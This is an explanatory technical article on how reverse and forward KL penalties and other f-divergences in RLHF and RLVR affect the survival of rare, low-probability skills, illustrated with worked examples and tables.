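# Reverse KL Regularization in RLHF and the Loss of Low-Probability Skills

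## What does the KL penalty in RLHF do, and what is a low-probability skill?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgments. People compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then pushes the language model toward responses that the second model scores highly. Most versions also subtract a penalty from that score, which grows as the language model drifts from its original version. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions, taken in the direction known as reverse KL.

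The direction of the KL divergence matters for behaviors the model rarely produces. If the starting model solved a problem by an unusual method in one attempt out of a hundred, training can nearly eliminate that method while adding very little to the penalty. Researchers disagree about how much of the loss of such skills in practice comes from the penalty, and about whether a different divergence would prevent it.

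### The policy, the reference and the reward

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares generation to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, where each piece is as long as its token is probable. The dart hits the longest piece most often, but it still misses a token with probability 0.45 more than half the time. Every piece has some length, so a model that has "lost" a response still gives it some probability, but so little that nobody will ever see it.

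In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, written π. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from. In RLHF, that model has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example responses. The reward, r, is a number that scores a response to a prompt.

In one of the first applications of RLHF to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four continuations of a text, asked them to pick the best, and trained a reward model to predict the pick. They then trained a version of GPT-2 on the reward minus β·log(π/π_ref), the log-ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give to the response. Averaged over responses drawn from the policy, this comes to

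E[r] − β·KL(π || π_ref),

which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives as the standard objective. The coefficient β works as an exchange rate. At β = 0.1, one unit of KL costs as much as 0.1 of reward.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty mainly because the reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data, so its scores mean little once the policy moves far from such text. They also described the penalty as an entropy bonus, which discourages the policy from concentrating on a few outputs. In their style tasks, people judged only the style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, applies the penalty at every token to limit over-optimization of the reward model.

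Without a KL penalty, maximizing even a correct reward favours a policy that produces only the single best response, which is undesirable in a language model however good that response is. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) calls this distribution collapse and cites earlier work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which maximizing reward made samples less fluent and less varied.

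### Three ways of training on the same objective

In RLHF proper, a reward model provides the reward, and the usual optimizer has been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO needs another network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that marks each response right or wrong, for instance by checking a final answer or running code against tests. RLVR commonly uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses from the policy and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one response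 in a group of 16 is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0, the correct one scores nearly 4 and each wrong one about −0.25. If all 16 earn the same reward, the group provides no reward signal. GRPO keeps the KL term but adds it directly to the loss instead of including it in the reward.

The strength of the penalty varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04 with 64 responses per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the same laboratory, used 0.001 with 16. It also replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps, in a run of 10,400 steps for the first model it describes, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The penalty then measures only drift since the last replacement. If the policy had already stopped doing something by that point, the new reference doesn't do it either, so the penalty no longer pulls the policy back toward it.

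Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both the separate reward model and the sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution. That solution lets them write the reward of a response as β·log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. For two responses to the same prompt the extra term cancels, so a pair consisting of a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l is enough to train on. The loss is

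−log σ( β·log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β·log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Minimizing it raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference.

Rafailov and colleagues also credit the KL constraint with maintaining diversity and preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. That is fair when the alternative is no penalty, but it doesn't establish how improbable a response can be and still be protected. A response with a probability of 1% is much harder to preserve than one with a probability of 30%.

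Some laboratories have since dropped the KL penalty. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and that the recipe for Kimi K3 has neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. If those models have lost rare abilities, the KL penalty is not the cause.

### The two directions of KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, which is why it has a direction. Both versions add up log-ratios over all responses y, but with different weights:

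- Reverse KL: KL(π || π_ref) = Σ π(y)·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]
- Forward KL: KL(π_ref || π) = Σ π_ref(y)·log[π_ref(y)/π(y)]

Reverse KL and forward KL are both zero when the trained policy and the reference model have the same distribution, and positive otherwise. Reverse KL averages over the trained policy's outputs, while forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs.

Take a mathematics problem with three possible responses: a solution by algebra, a solution by checking cases, and a solution by a geometric argument. The reference gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. After training, the geometric solution has fallen to 1% and the other two have each grown by a tenth. With natural logarithms the sums are:

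| Response | π_ref | π | Term in reverse KL | Term in forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.063 | −0.057 |
| Cases | 0.30 | 0.33 | +0.031 | −0.029 |
| Geometry | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.023 | +0.230 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.071 | 0.144 |

The geometric solution has lost nine tenths of its probability. Forward KL weights that loss by the reference's probability of 10%, and the resulting term dominates the total. Reverse KL weights it by the 1% that is left, and because the log of a ratio below one is negative, the term reduces the sum. Reverse KL is positive here because the other two responses became modestly more likely. If the geometric solution had vanished entirely, forward KL would be infinite and reverse KL would be 0.105.

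Swapping the two columns of probabilities, so that training raises the geometric solution from 1% to 10%, also swaps the totals, making reverse KL the larger one. In this example, the penalty for taking up a response that the reference rarely gave is therefore about twice the penalty for nearly abandoning one that it gave fairly often. This suits the penalty's original purpose, since Ziegler and colleagues were concerned that the policy would produce text unlike anything the reward model had seen.

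Reverse KL is also a practical choice because online training already samples responses from the policy, and the log-ratio on those responses estimates reverse KL with little extra computation. By contrast, Lambert shows that minimizing the ordinary loss in supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to minimizing forward KL between the training data, rather than the reference policy, and the model.

### One bell curve, two peaks

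Textbooks describe the asymmetry by calling reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering. The usual illustration, found in Christopher Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* among other places, fits a single bell curve (a Gaussian) to a target distribution with two separate peaks. The fitted curve represents the policy, but the target is not the reference policy.

If the peaks are at −4 and +4, each with a standard deviation of 1 and half of the probability, minimizing the reverse KL, KL(curve || target), fits the curve to one peak and leaves the other uncovered, with a divergence of about 0.69. Minimizing KL(target || curve) matches the target's overall mean and spread. This gives a curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 4.1, which covers both peaks but is highest between them, where the target has almost no probability. The reverse KL of this wide curve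 is about 2.1, three times that of the curve on one peak.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) applies Kevin Murphy's textbook account of reverse KL to reasoning models. It argues that current RLVR methods all minimize reverse KL and are therefore susceptible to mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on a single solution.

That inference depends on the fitted family being too simple to match its target. A single bell curve has one peak, so it can only fit one of the target's peaks or spread across both. If the family allows two bell curves, both directions of KL have the same best answer, an exact copy of the target with a divergence of zero. A large language model is flexible enough to represent many kinds of response at once. Lambert raises the same objection. Whether such a flexible policy drops any kind of response depends on its target, which under the KL penalty is the reference distribution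 reweighted by reward, and on whether training reaches that target.

### Modes, rare skills and pass@k

On a bell curve, a mode is a peak. Language models need a looser definition because they rarely produce exactly the same response twice. Even if every token in a 200-token response had a probability of 0.9, the model would produce that exact response less than once in a billion samples on average. Here, a mode is a group of similar responses that together hold their own share of probability. For example, all the algebraic solutions to a problem form one mode, however they are worded, and all the geometric solutions form another.

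A rare skill is one that the reference policy shows in only a small fraction of its samples on a prompt. It might be an unusual proof method, such as a counting argument where nearly every sample uses induction. It might be an uncommon register, such as plain, slightly old-fashioned prose in a condolence letter where almost every sample uses the same warm phrases. It might also be a minority answer to an open question, such as choosing legislators by lot when a user asks how to improve a parliament. Rarity depends on the prompt, so counting arguments may be common when the user asks for one.

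A low-probability output can still be valuable. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a coding assistant should favor the high-quality code in its training data even though such code may be rare there. But many rare outputs are bad. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a model that puts 3% of its probability at each step on implausible tokens. Over 500 tokens it will almost certainly produce at least one, which can derail everything after it. Training is meant to narrow the model's outputs somewhat, but a rare skill and a rare mistake can have the same probability under the reference model.

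The standard way to measure rare successes is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each response is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

On a benchmark, p differs from problem to problem, and the reported figure is the average of pass@k over the problems.

For a skill that appears in 1% of samples, pass@1 is 1%, pass@10 is just under 10%, pass@100 is 63% and pass@500 is above 99%. If training cuts the skill to one sample in ten thousand, pass@1 on that problem falls by less than a percentage point, which would hardly show in an ordinary accuracy score, while pass@100 falls from 63% to 1%.

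This matters most where something can pick out the one good response, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Voting among samples raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 77.9% to 86.7% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, but voting cannot select a correct answer that turns up once in a hundred samples if a wrong answer turns up more often. The formula also applies during training, because GRPO can only reward a method that appears in the group of responses it samples. A method used in 1% of responses appears at least once in 47% of groups of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, and in 15% of groups of 16, the size in *DeepSeek-R1*.

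## What does reverse KL charge for dropping a rare mode?

Suppose the reference policy proves a certain theorem by a counting argument in 1% of its samples and by induction in the other 99%. Training might keep the counting argument at the same frequency, make it rarer or eliminate it. The reverse KL penalty for each outcome depends on ε, the probability of the rare mode (here, the counting argument) under the reference policy, and δ, its probability under the trained policy.

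### The price of a 1% mode

Assume that training changes only how often the counting argument appears, so that responses within each mode keep their relative frequencies. Every counting response then has the same ratio π/π_ref, namely δ/ε, and every other response has the ratio (1 − δ)/(1 − ε). Reverse KL averages the logarithms of these ratios over the policy's own responses. A share δ of those are counting arguments, so

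KL(π || π_ref) = δ·ln(δ/ε) + (1 − δ)·ln[(1 − δ)/(1 − ε)].

As δ goes to 0, the first term vanishes because δ shrinks much faster than its logarithm grows. The second term tends to −ln(1 − ε), which is about ε when ε is small. Deleting a 1% mode therefore adds 0.01005 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) to the reverse KL.

Filtering gives the same number. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows that if a program samples from a model and rejects every response that breaks a rule, the KL divergence of the filtered output from the original model is −log of the acceptance rate. A filter that rejects all counting arguments accepts 99% of samples, so the divergence is −ln 0.99, or 0.01005. The paper also shows that the filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original of all distributions that obey the rule. A policy that drops counting arguments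 therefore has a divergence of at least 0.01005, and more if it also distorts its induction proofs.

The reverse KL penalty for deleting a 1% mode is small, about 0.010. If a model used two methods equally often and training shifted them to 60% and 40%, the penalty would be 0.020, twice as large, although both methods would still be in regular use. The penalty for deletion depends only on the total probability removed, so deleting ten skills at 0.1% each carries the same penalty as deleting one skill at 1%.

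Reverse KL penalizes making a rare mode dominant far more than deleting it. To make the counting argument the only method, a filter would have to reject 99% of samples, which incurs a penalty of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. That is more than 450 times the penalty for deleting it. *CARE-RFT* (2026) criticizes reverse KL because the penalty has no upper limit where the reference probability approaches zero and the policy's doesn't, so it can block new lines of reasoning. In its experiments, training without the penalty improved scores on the MATH benchmark more, but training with it preserved calibration and factual accuracy.

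### How much more does forward KL cost?

Forward KL weights the same log-ratios by the reference's probabilities:

KL(π_ref || π) = ε·ln(ε/δ) + (1 − ε)·ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − δ)].

As δ goes to 0, the first term grows without limit. For a mode that starts at 1%, the two divergences compare as follows:

| Probability after training | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0015 | 0.0019 |
| 0.1% | 0.0067 | 0.0141 |
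| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.0362 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.0100 | 0.0822 |
| 0 | 0.01005 | infinite |

Most of the reverse KL penalty for dropping a rare mode comes from the early reductions in its probability. The first tenfold cut, from 1% to 0.1%, accounts for two thirds of the total, and going from 0.01% to zero adds only 0.0006 nats. Under forward KL, once the mode has become very rare, each further halving adds about 0.007 nats.

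Aboulalaâ calls forward KL zero-avoiding because of that infinite penalty. But ε multiplies the logarithm, so the penalty grows very slowly when the mode is rare. Forward KL reaches one nat only when the probability of the counting argument has fallen to about 10⁻⁴⁶. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that whole sequences can have astronomically small probabilities, so values that small are possible. A cut from 1% to 0.01% nearly eliminates pass@100 on the problem, but it raises forward KL to only 0.036 nats, which is nearly four times the reverse KL penalty but still small.

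*TMPO* (Li, Zhu et al., 2026) trains an image generator to match a target distribution built from rewards. It argues that this covers all modes because KL(target || policy) goes to infinity when the policy drops one. The limit is correct, but the protection it gives depends on the mode's weight in the target. *TMPO* compares 27 images at a time, so an average image has almost 4% of the target's probability, and the penalty for losing it rises about four times as fast as for a 1% mode.

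Forward KL also penalizes a policy less than reverse KL does for giving probability to responses the reference never gives. Aboulalaâ writes that forward KL places no penalty on probability given to things absent from the data. That is true of the individual terms in the sum, but the policy has to take that probability from responses the reference does give, and forward KL penalizes this. A policy that moved 1% of its probability to such absent responses would have a forward KL of −ln 0.99, again 0.01005, and an infinite reverse KL.

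### Other f-divergences

Both KLs belong to a larger family. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replace the usual penalty with a general f-divergence,

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y)·f(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the generator f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Writing u for the ratio π/π_ref, f(u) = u ln u gives reverse KL and f(u) = −ln u gives forward KL. In the two-mode example, deletion costs

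ε·f(0) + (1 − ε)·f(1/(1 − ε)).

Two adjustments make this formula easy to read. The first is to add a multiple of u − 1 to f, which leaves the divergence unchanged because the ratio u always averages 1 under the reference. Shannon (2020), in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, chooses the multiple that makes the slope of f zero at u = 1. Reverse KL then has the generator u ln u − u + 1. The second term of the formula shrinks to order ε², so the penalty for deleting the mode is close to ε·f(0).

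The second adjustment is to multiply f by a constant so that its second derivative at 1, f''(1), equals 1. Shannon shows that for small changes every f-divergence is approximately

½·f''(1)·Σ (π − π_ref)²/π_ref.

With f''(1) = 1, all the divergences give nearly the same penalty for small changes in the policy. Lowering the probability of the counting argument from 1% to 0.9% adds about 0.00005 to the penalty under any of them. A given β therefore has nearly the same effect at the start of training whichever divergence is used, and the penalties differ noticeably only when the policy moves far from the reference.

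Without this scaling, the comparison is misleading. Wang and colleagues list the generators in their common textbook forms, where the penalty for deletion is about ε under both reverse KL and chi-squared, and 0.69ε under Jensen–Shannon. That would make Jensen–Shannon the weakest protection. Scaling halves the chi-squared penalty and doubles the Jensen–Shannon penalty, which puts Jensen–Shannon above reverse KL. An experiment that swaps one unscaled generator for another at the same β is therefore partly comparing penalties of different strengths.

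These are the scaled prices for small ε:

| Divergence | Scaled generator f(u) | Tenfold cut | Deletion | Slope f' at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared (α = −1) | ½(u − 1)² | 0.41ε | 0.5ε | −1 |
| Reverse KL (α = 0) | u ln u − u + 1 | 0.67ε | ε | −∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2u ln u − 2(u + 1) ln[(u + 1)/2] | 0.85ε | 1.39ε | −∞ |
| Squared Hellinger (α = 0.5) | 2(1 − √u)² | 0.94ε | 2ε | −∞ |
| Forward KL (α = 1) | −ln u + u − 1 | 1.40ε | infinite | −∞ |

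The approximation is good at ε = 0.01, where the exact divergences for deleting the mode are 0.00505, 0.01005, 0.0139 and 0.0201 for the first four rows. Jensen–Shannon compares each policy with the average of the two, and its divergence for deletion is (2 ln 2)ε, or about 1.39ε. Squared Hellinger sums the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities.

For the α-divergences, the generator that Wang and colleagues give needs no rescaling, and setting u = 0 in it gives a penalty of about ε/(1 − α) for deleting the mode. The penalty is 2ε at α = 0.5 and 10ε at α = 0.9, and it becomes infinite at α = 1, which is forward KL. The divergences differ much less when the mode is reduced but not deleted, even if the reduction is large enough to ruin pass@100. For a tenfold cut, even forward KL's penalty is only about twice that of reverse KL.

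Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, can't be included in the table because its generator has a kink at u = 1 and so has no second derivative there to scale by. Its penalty equals the probability removed from a mode, so deleting the mode entirely gives a penalty of exactly ε.

The labels mode-seeking and mass-covering do not capture some of these differences. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, classify divergences by how fast f'' grows as u approaches 0 or infinity. They point out that Jensen–Shannon and the Jeffreys divergence, which is the average of the two KLs, are neither mode-seeking nor mass-covering but behave very differently. For example, deleting a mode incurs a finite penalty under Jensen–Shannon and an infinite one under Jeffreys. In general, the penalty is finite if f''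 grows more slowly than 1/u² as u goes to 0.

### Total price and marginal price

The total penalty is the penalty for removing a mode entirely. The marginal penalty is the penalty for removing the next small piece of its probability, and it depends on the slope of f. With the scaled generators, it is close to −f'(δ/ε) per unit of probability. For reverse KL, the total penalty is finite even though the marginal penalty becomes infinite as the mode's probability approaches zero.

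Suppose the counting argument's probability has fallen from 1% to one in a million, a ratio of 1/10,000. Per unit of probability removed, reducing it further adds about 1 to the penalty under chi-squared, 9.2 under reverse KL, 17 under Jensen–Shannon, 198 under squared Hellinger and 9,999 under forward KL. The reverse KL rate keeps rising as the mode shrinks, but only logarithmically, and so little probability remains that removing the last millionth would add only about 0.00001 nats in total. With no divergence penalty, the rate is zero throughout. Li and colleagues make this point about reward maximization for image generators, where a sample's score depends on its reward and not on how probable the policy makes it, so dropping a mode brings no direct penalty.

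The slope of the penalty at zero probability determines whether the best policy can drop a mode entirely. Belousov and Peters (2018), in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*, showed this for bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions. If f' goes to minus infinity at 0, the new policy must keep some probability on every action the old one used, because as an action's probability nears zero, the penalty for removing more outweighs any finite gain in reward. If f' is finite at 0, actions with poor enough rewards can get probability zero. Among α-divergences, this is possible only when α is below 0. Reverse KL is the boundary case, α = 0, so it doesn't allow exact deletion. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) proves the corresponding result for the RLHF objective.

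Belousov and Peters give the threshold for the chi-squared penalty. With the scaled generator, the best policy keeps every action as long as β is larger than the biggest shortfall of any action's reward below the reference policy's average. Below that threshold, the worst action gets zero probability. At β = 0.1, a response scoring 0.2 below the average would lose all its probability if every other response scored close to the average. *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found the same pattern in a randomly generated decision problem with ten actions. When the penalty weight was small, some actions got zero probability under every penalty tested except Shannon entropy, which is equivalent to a reverse KL penalty toward a uniform reference.

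Mixing divergences can change the marginal penalty for making a mode rarer without raising the total penalty for deleting it. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a sum of reverse KL and chi-squared, which earlier work proposed as a stronger guard against over-optimization of the reward model. The logarithm in the reverse KL part makes the slope at 0 infinite, which rules out exact deletion. After scaling, though, the mixture's total penalty for deletion is only two thirds of ε, less than under reverse KL alone. Its heaviest penalties are for responses that become much more probable than they were under the reference.

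The marginal penalty for lowering a mode's probability grows without bound as that probability approaches zero, but this protects the mode only weakly in practice, because the mode can become too rare to appear in samples long before then. The penalty also protects bad outputs. As *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) observes, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps some probability on bad outputs if the original model could produce them. Lowering that probability further would reduce the reward minus the penalty.

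### When does deletion pay?

Deleting a mode pays, compared with leaving it alone, when the gain in expected reward exceeds β times the price of deletion.

The gain from deleting the mode is also proportional to ε. If its responses score g less than the others on average, deleting it raises the expected reward by ε·g. It also raises the reverse KL penalty by about β·ε, so ε cancels and deletion improves the objective when g is greater than about β. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one. Induction proofs are right 95% of the time, and counting arguments, which make up 1% of responses, are right 80% of the time. Deleting the counting arguments raises the expected reward by 0.0015. At β = 0.1 it raises the penalty by only 0.0010, so the objective is higher without them.

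Rarity by itself therefore hardly changes the threshold for deleting a mode. Deleting a mode with a probability of 30% improves the objective when g exceeds 1.19β, compared with 1.005β for a mode at 1%. But for the rare mode, the reward gain and the KL penalty are both tiny, so an error in either matters more.

The value of β can matter as much as the choice of divergence. Under forward KL, no gain justifies deleting a mode completely, but cutting a 1% mode to one in a million improves the objective when g exceeds 8.2β. At β = 0.1, that requires a shortfall of 82 percentage points in accuracy. At β = 0.001, the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, less than one percentage point would be enough if rewards entered the objective unchanged, though GRPO rescales them, which shifts the threshold. With a coefficient this small, forward KL would do little to protect a rare method that is even slightly less reliable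 than the common one.

These comparisons involve only two options, and the best policy usually lies between them. It lowers a mode's probability until β times the marginal increase in KL equals the mode's shortfall in reward. This condition also determines the exact form of the optimum. If counting arguments earn the same reward as induction proofs, there is no shortfall, so even a penalty of 0.01β for dropping counting arguments makes it better to keep them at 1%.

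## Does the best policy under the penalty drop rare modes?

The best policy under a reverse KL penalty never removes a mode completely. If a rare mode earns the same reward as the common ones, its probability relative to theirs doesn't change. But if it earns even slightly less, a small β can make it so improbable that nobody would sample it. A forward KL penalty slows this decline but doesn't stop it.

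### The tilted distribution

The optimum has an exact formula. For a single prompt, the objective E[r] − β·KL(π || π_ref) is one average over responses y drawn from the policy:

J(π) = −β·E[ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β ].

The last two terms together are minus the logarithm of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Over all responses these products don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a probability distribution:

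π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

This is the tilted distribution. Each extra β of reward multiplies a response's odds by e, or about 2.7. Putting π* back into the objective gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π || π*).

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing KL(π || π*). That divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so the tilted distribution π* is the only optimal policy.

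*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the tilted distribution as the posterior. On this view, fine-tuning can go wrong because the target is bad or because training fails to reach it. What the best policy does depends only on the target.

### Two reverse KLs

Reverse KL now appears both as the penalty KL(π || π_ref), which measures drift from the reference, and as KL(π || π*), which measures how well the policy fits the target. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* explicitly distinguishes the two, but later papers often call reverse KL mode-seeking without specifying which one they mean. *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes a way to stabilize reinforcement learning, applies "mode-seeking" to the penalty, since reverse KL penalizes samples that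 are unlikely under the reference but not the omission of valid responses. *Beyond Mode Collapse* applies the term to the fit, and so proposes approximating forward KL toward a target built from rewards.

Neither forward nor reverse KL by itself explains why an optimal policy would lose a mode. If every response earned the same reward, the best policy would be the reference, including its rare modes. A policy flexible enough to match its target gains nothing by leaving out one of the target's modes. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, proved this for a model made of two bell curves, one for old behavior and one for new. Minimizing reverse KL toward a target that contained both led to the target, with the old behavior's share intact.

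In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fitted a table of freely adjustable probabilities, instead of a single bell curve, to a two-peaked target, and both directions of KL recovered both peaks. They argue that with common settings the target itself is concentrated on one mode, so perfect optimization would produce the collapse that people blame on training.

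### When do two responses keep their odds?

Z cancels when the formula compares two responses, which leaves

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

When the two responses have equal rewards, the last term is zero and they keep their reference odds at any β. This is usual in RLVR, where every correct response gets a reward of 1. Suppose the reference gives a correct induction proof 49% of the time, a correct counting argument 1% of the time and a wrong proof otherwise. As β approaches zero, the wrong proofs disappear and the probabilities of the two correct proofs double, to 98% and 2%. The limit is the filtered model, which is the reference policy conditioned on the response being correct. The chance of seeing a correct counting argument in 100 samples rises from 63% under the reference to 87% under the filtered model.

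GX-Chen and colleagues would still call that a collapsed distribution, because their demanding standard counts a solution as multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability. The objective does nothing to make the counting argument more likely relative to induction, so it doesn't help anyone who wants training to make rare methods common. But the equal-reward result is reassuring for anyone worried about losing a skill the reference already had, at least at the optimum. Actual training can do worse. When GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a model equally for answering 1 or 2, all but one of the runs without their remedy ended up giving a single answer.

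When rewards differ, the odds between two responses under the best policy change exponentially with the reward gap. If the two are equally likely under the reference, a gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward response e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. Even a response that is 99 times as likely under the reference loses that advantage if its reward is lower by about 4.6β, or 0.0046 at the same β.

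The same arithmetic can favor a rare mode. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two good modes, one with reward 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, the other with reward 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. In ordinary terms the reference gives the worse option 1.7% and the better one 0.26%. The two are equally likely in the target when

β = (1.0 − 0.75)/(5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132.

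The best policy gives more probability to the common mode when β is above a threshold, and to the higher-scoring mode when β is below it. In an experiment that trained a toy policy with 100 possible outputs, the switch happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Lowering β therefore helps a rare skill that scores higher than the usual approach and hurts one that scores lower.

At the optimum, a rare mode disappears because it earns less reward and the KL penalty is too weak to make up for that. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the penalty only opposes. The formula for the best policy supports this, since the policy returns to the reference as β grows, and only the highest-scoring responses survive as β goes to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025)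 instead concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the best policy never rules out a response completely. But a method with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁵ would almost never be sampled in practice.

### Less reliable methods

A checker scores each response 1 or 0 rather than scoring its method by average success rate, so the tilted distribution suppresses wrong proofs from every method and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. In the earlier example, induction proofs were correct 95% of the time, while counting arguments made up 1% of responses and were correct 80% of the time. The share of counting arguments falls from 1% to no lower than 0.84%, however small β becomes.

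That loss is mild, but it assumes that the policy can avoid the particular counting arguments that will turn out wrong. Suppose instead that the policy can only choose which method to start. Each method is then worth its average reward, and the gap of 0.15 between those averages goes into the exponent. The share of counting arguments falls to 0.05% at β = 0.05 and to about three in a billion at β = 0.01.

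*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses RLVR at this level, with one reward for each strategy, and arrives at the same exponential formula. It also derives a lower bound on the best strategy's share, and this bound approaches 100% when the strategy's reward lead over the others is large compared with β. Real models presumably fall between the two cases, since they can learn to avoid some of a method's errors but not all. The less a model can avoid these errors, the more the method's lower success rate counts against every response that uses the method, including the correct ones.

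### What changes under a forward KL penalty?

Replace the penalty with β·KL(π_ref || π). Adding a little probability to a response y now raises the expected reward at the rate r(y) and lowers the penalty at the rate β·π_ref(y)/π(y). At the optimum, the sum of the two rates must be the same for every response, since otherwise moving probability from one response to another would improve the objective. Calling that common value Λ and solving for the policy gives

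π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)).

Λ is larger than the highest reward and is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues derive this formula. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) also obtain it in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, for an idealized training step that stays close to the current policy. Responses with the same reward get the same multiplier, so forward KL, like reverse KL, leaves their relative odds unchanged and can't promote a rare correct answer over a common one.

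The penalties differ when rewards do. Take a common mode with 99% of the reference's probability and reward 1.0, and a rare mode with 1% and reward 0.9. At β = 0.05 the tilted distribution multiplies the rare mode's odds, 1 to 99, by e⁻², which brings it down to 0.14%. Under forward KL, Λ comes out at about 1.05, and the rare mode gets 0.05 × 0.01/0.15, or 0.33%. Other values of β give:

| β | Rare mode, reverse KL penalty | Rare mode, forward KL penalty |
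|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91% | 0.91% |
| 0.1 | 0.37% | 0.50% |
| 0.05 | 0.14% | 0.33% |
| 0.01 | 0.00005% | 0.09% |
| 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴% | 0.01% |

Both penalties let the rare mode shrink. Under reverse KL it shrinks exponentially in 1/β, and under forward KL it shrinks roughly in proportion to β once β is well below the reward gap. At β = 0.01, the chance that 100 samples include the rare mode falls from 63% to about 9% under forward KL and to 0.005% under reverse KL. Forward KL preserves more of the rare mode, but the term "mass-covering" still fits the resulting policy poorly.

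"Mass-covering" describes minimizing KL(target || π) for a fixed target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximizing reward under a forward KL penalty is not, in general, equivalent to this, so the label doesn't fit. Solving for such a target gives an expression that contains π itself, which means the target would change whenever the policy did. With a reverse KL penalty, the gradient is exactly that of reverse KL toward the tilted distribution, which is fixed.

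One could also keep the tilted distribution π* as the target and minimize KL(π* || π). This amounts to supervised fine-tuning on samples from π*, and GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that training on a model's own high-reward responses approximates it. Training might well behave better, but the optimum is still π*, so a flexible policy trained perfectly would also give the rare mode a probability of 0.00005% when β is 0.01.

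### Equal β is not equal strength

Forward KL preserves rare modes better in the table because the table compares the penalties at the same β, and at β = 0.05 forward KL is the stronger penalty here. Raising β to 0.091 under reverse KL produces the identical policy. With only two modes, either penalty can produce any policy the other can if β is adjusted.

A fairer comparison needs a third kind of response. Let the reference give the common mode 89%, the rare mode 1% and plainly wrong answers 10%, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0. These two settings both reach an average reward of 0.995:

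| Penalty | β | Rare mode | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.05 | 0.35% | 0.48% |
| Reverse KL | 0.31 | 0.80% | 0.44% |

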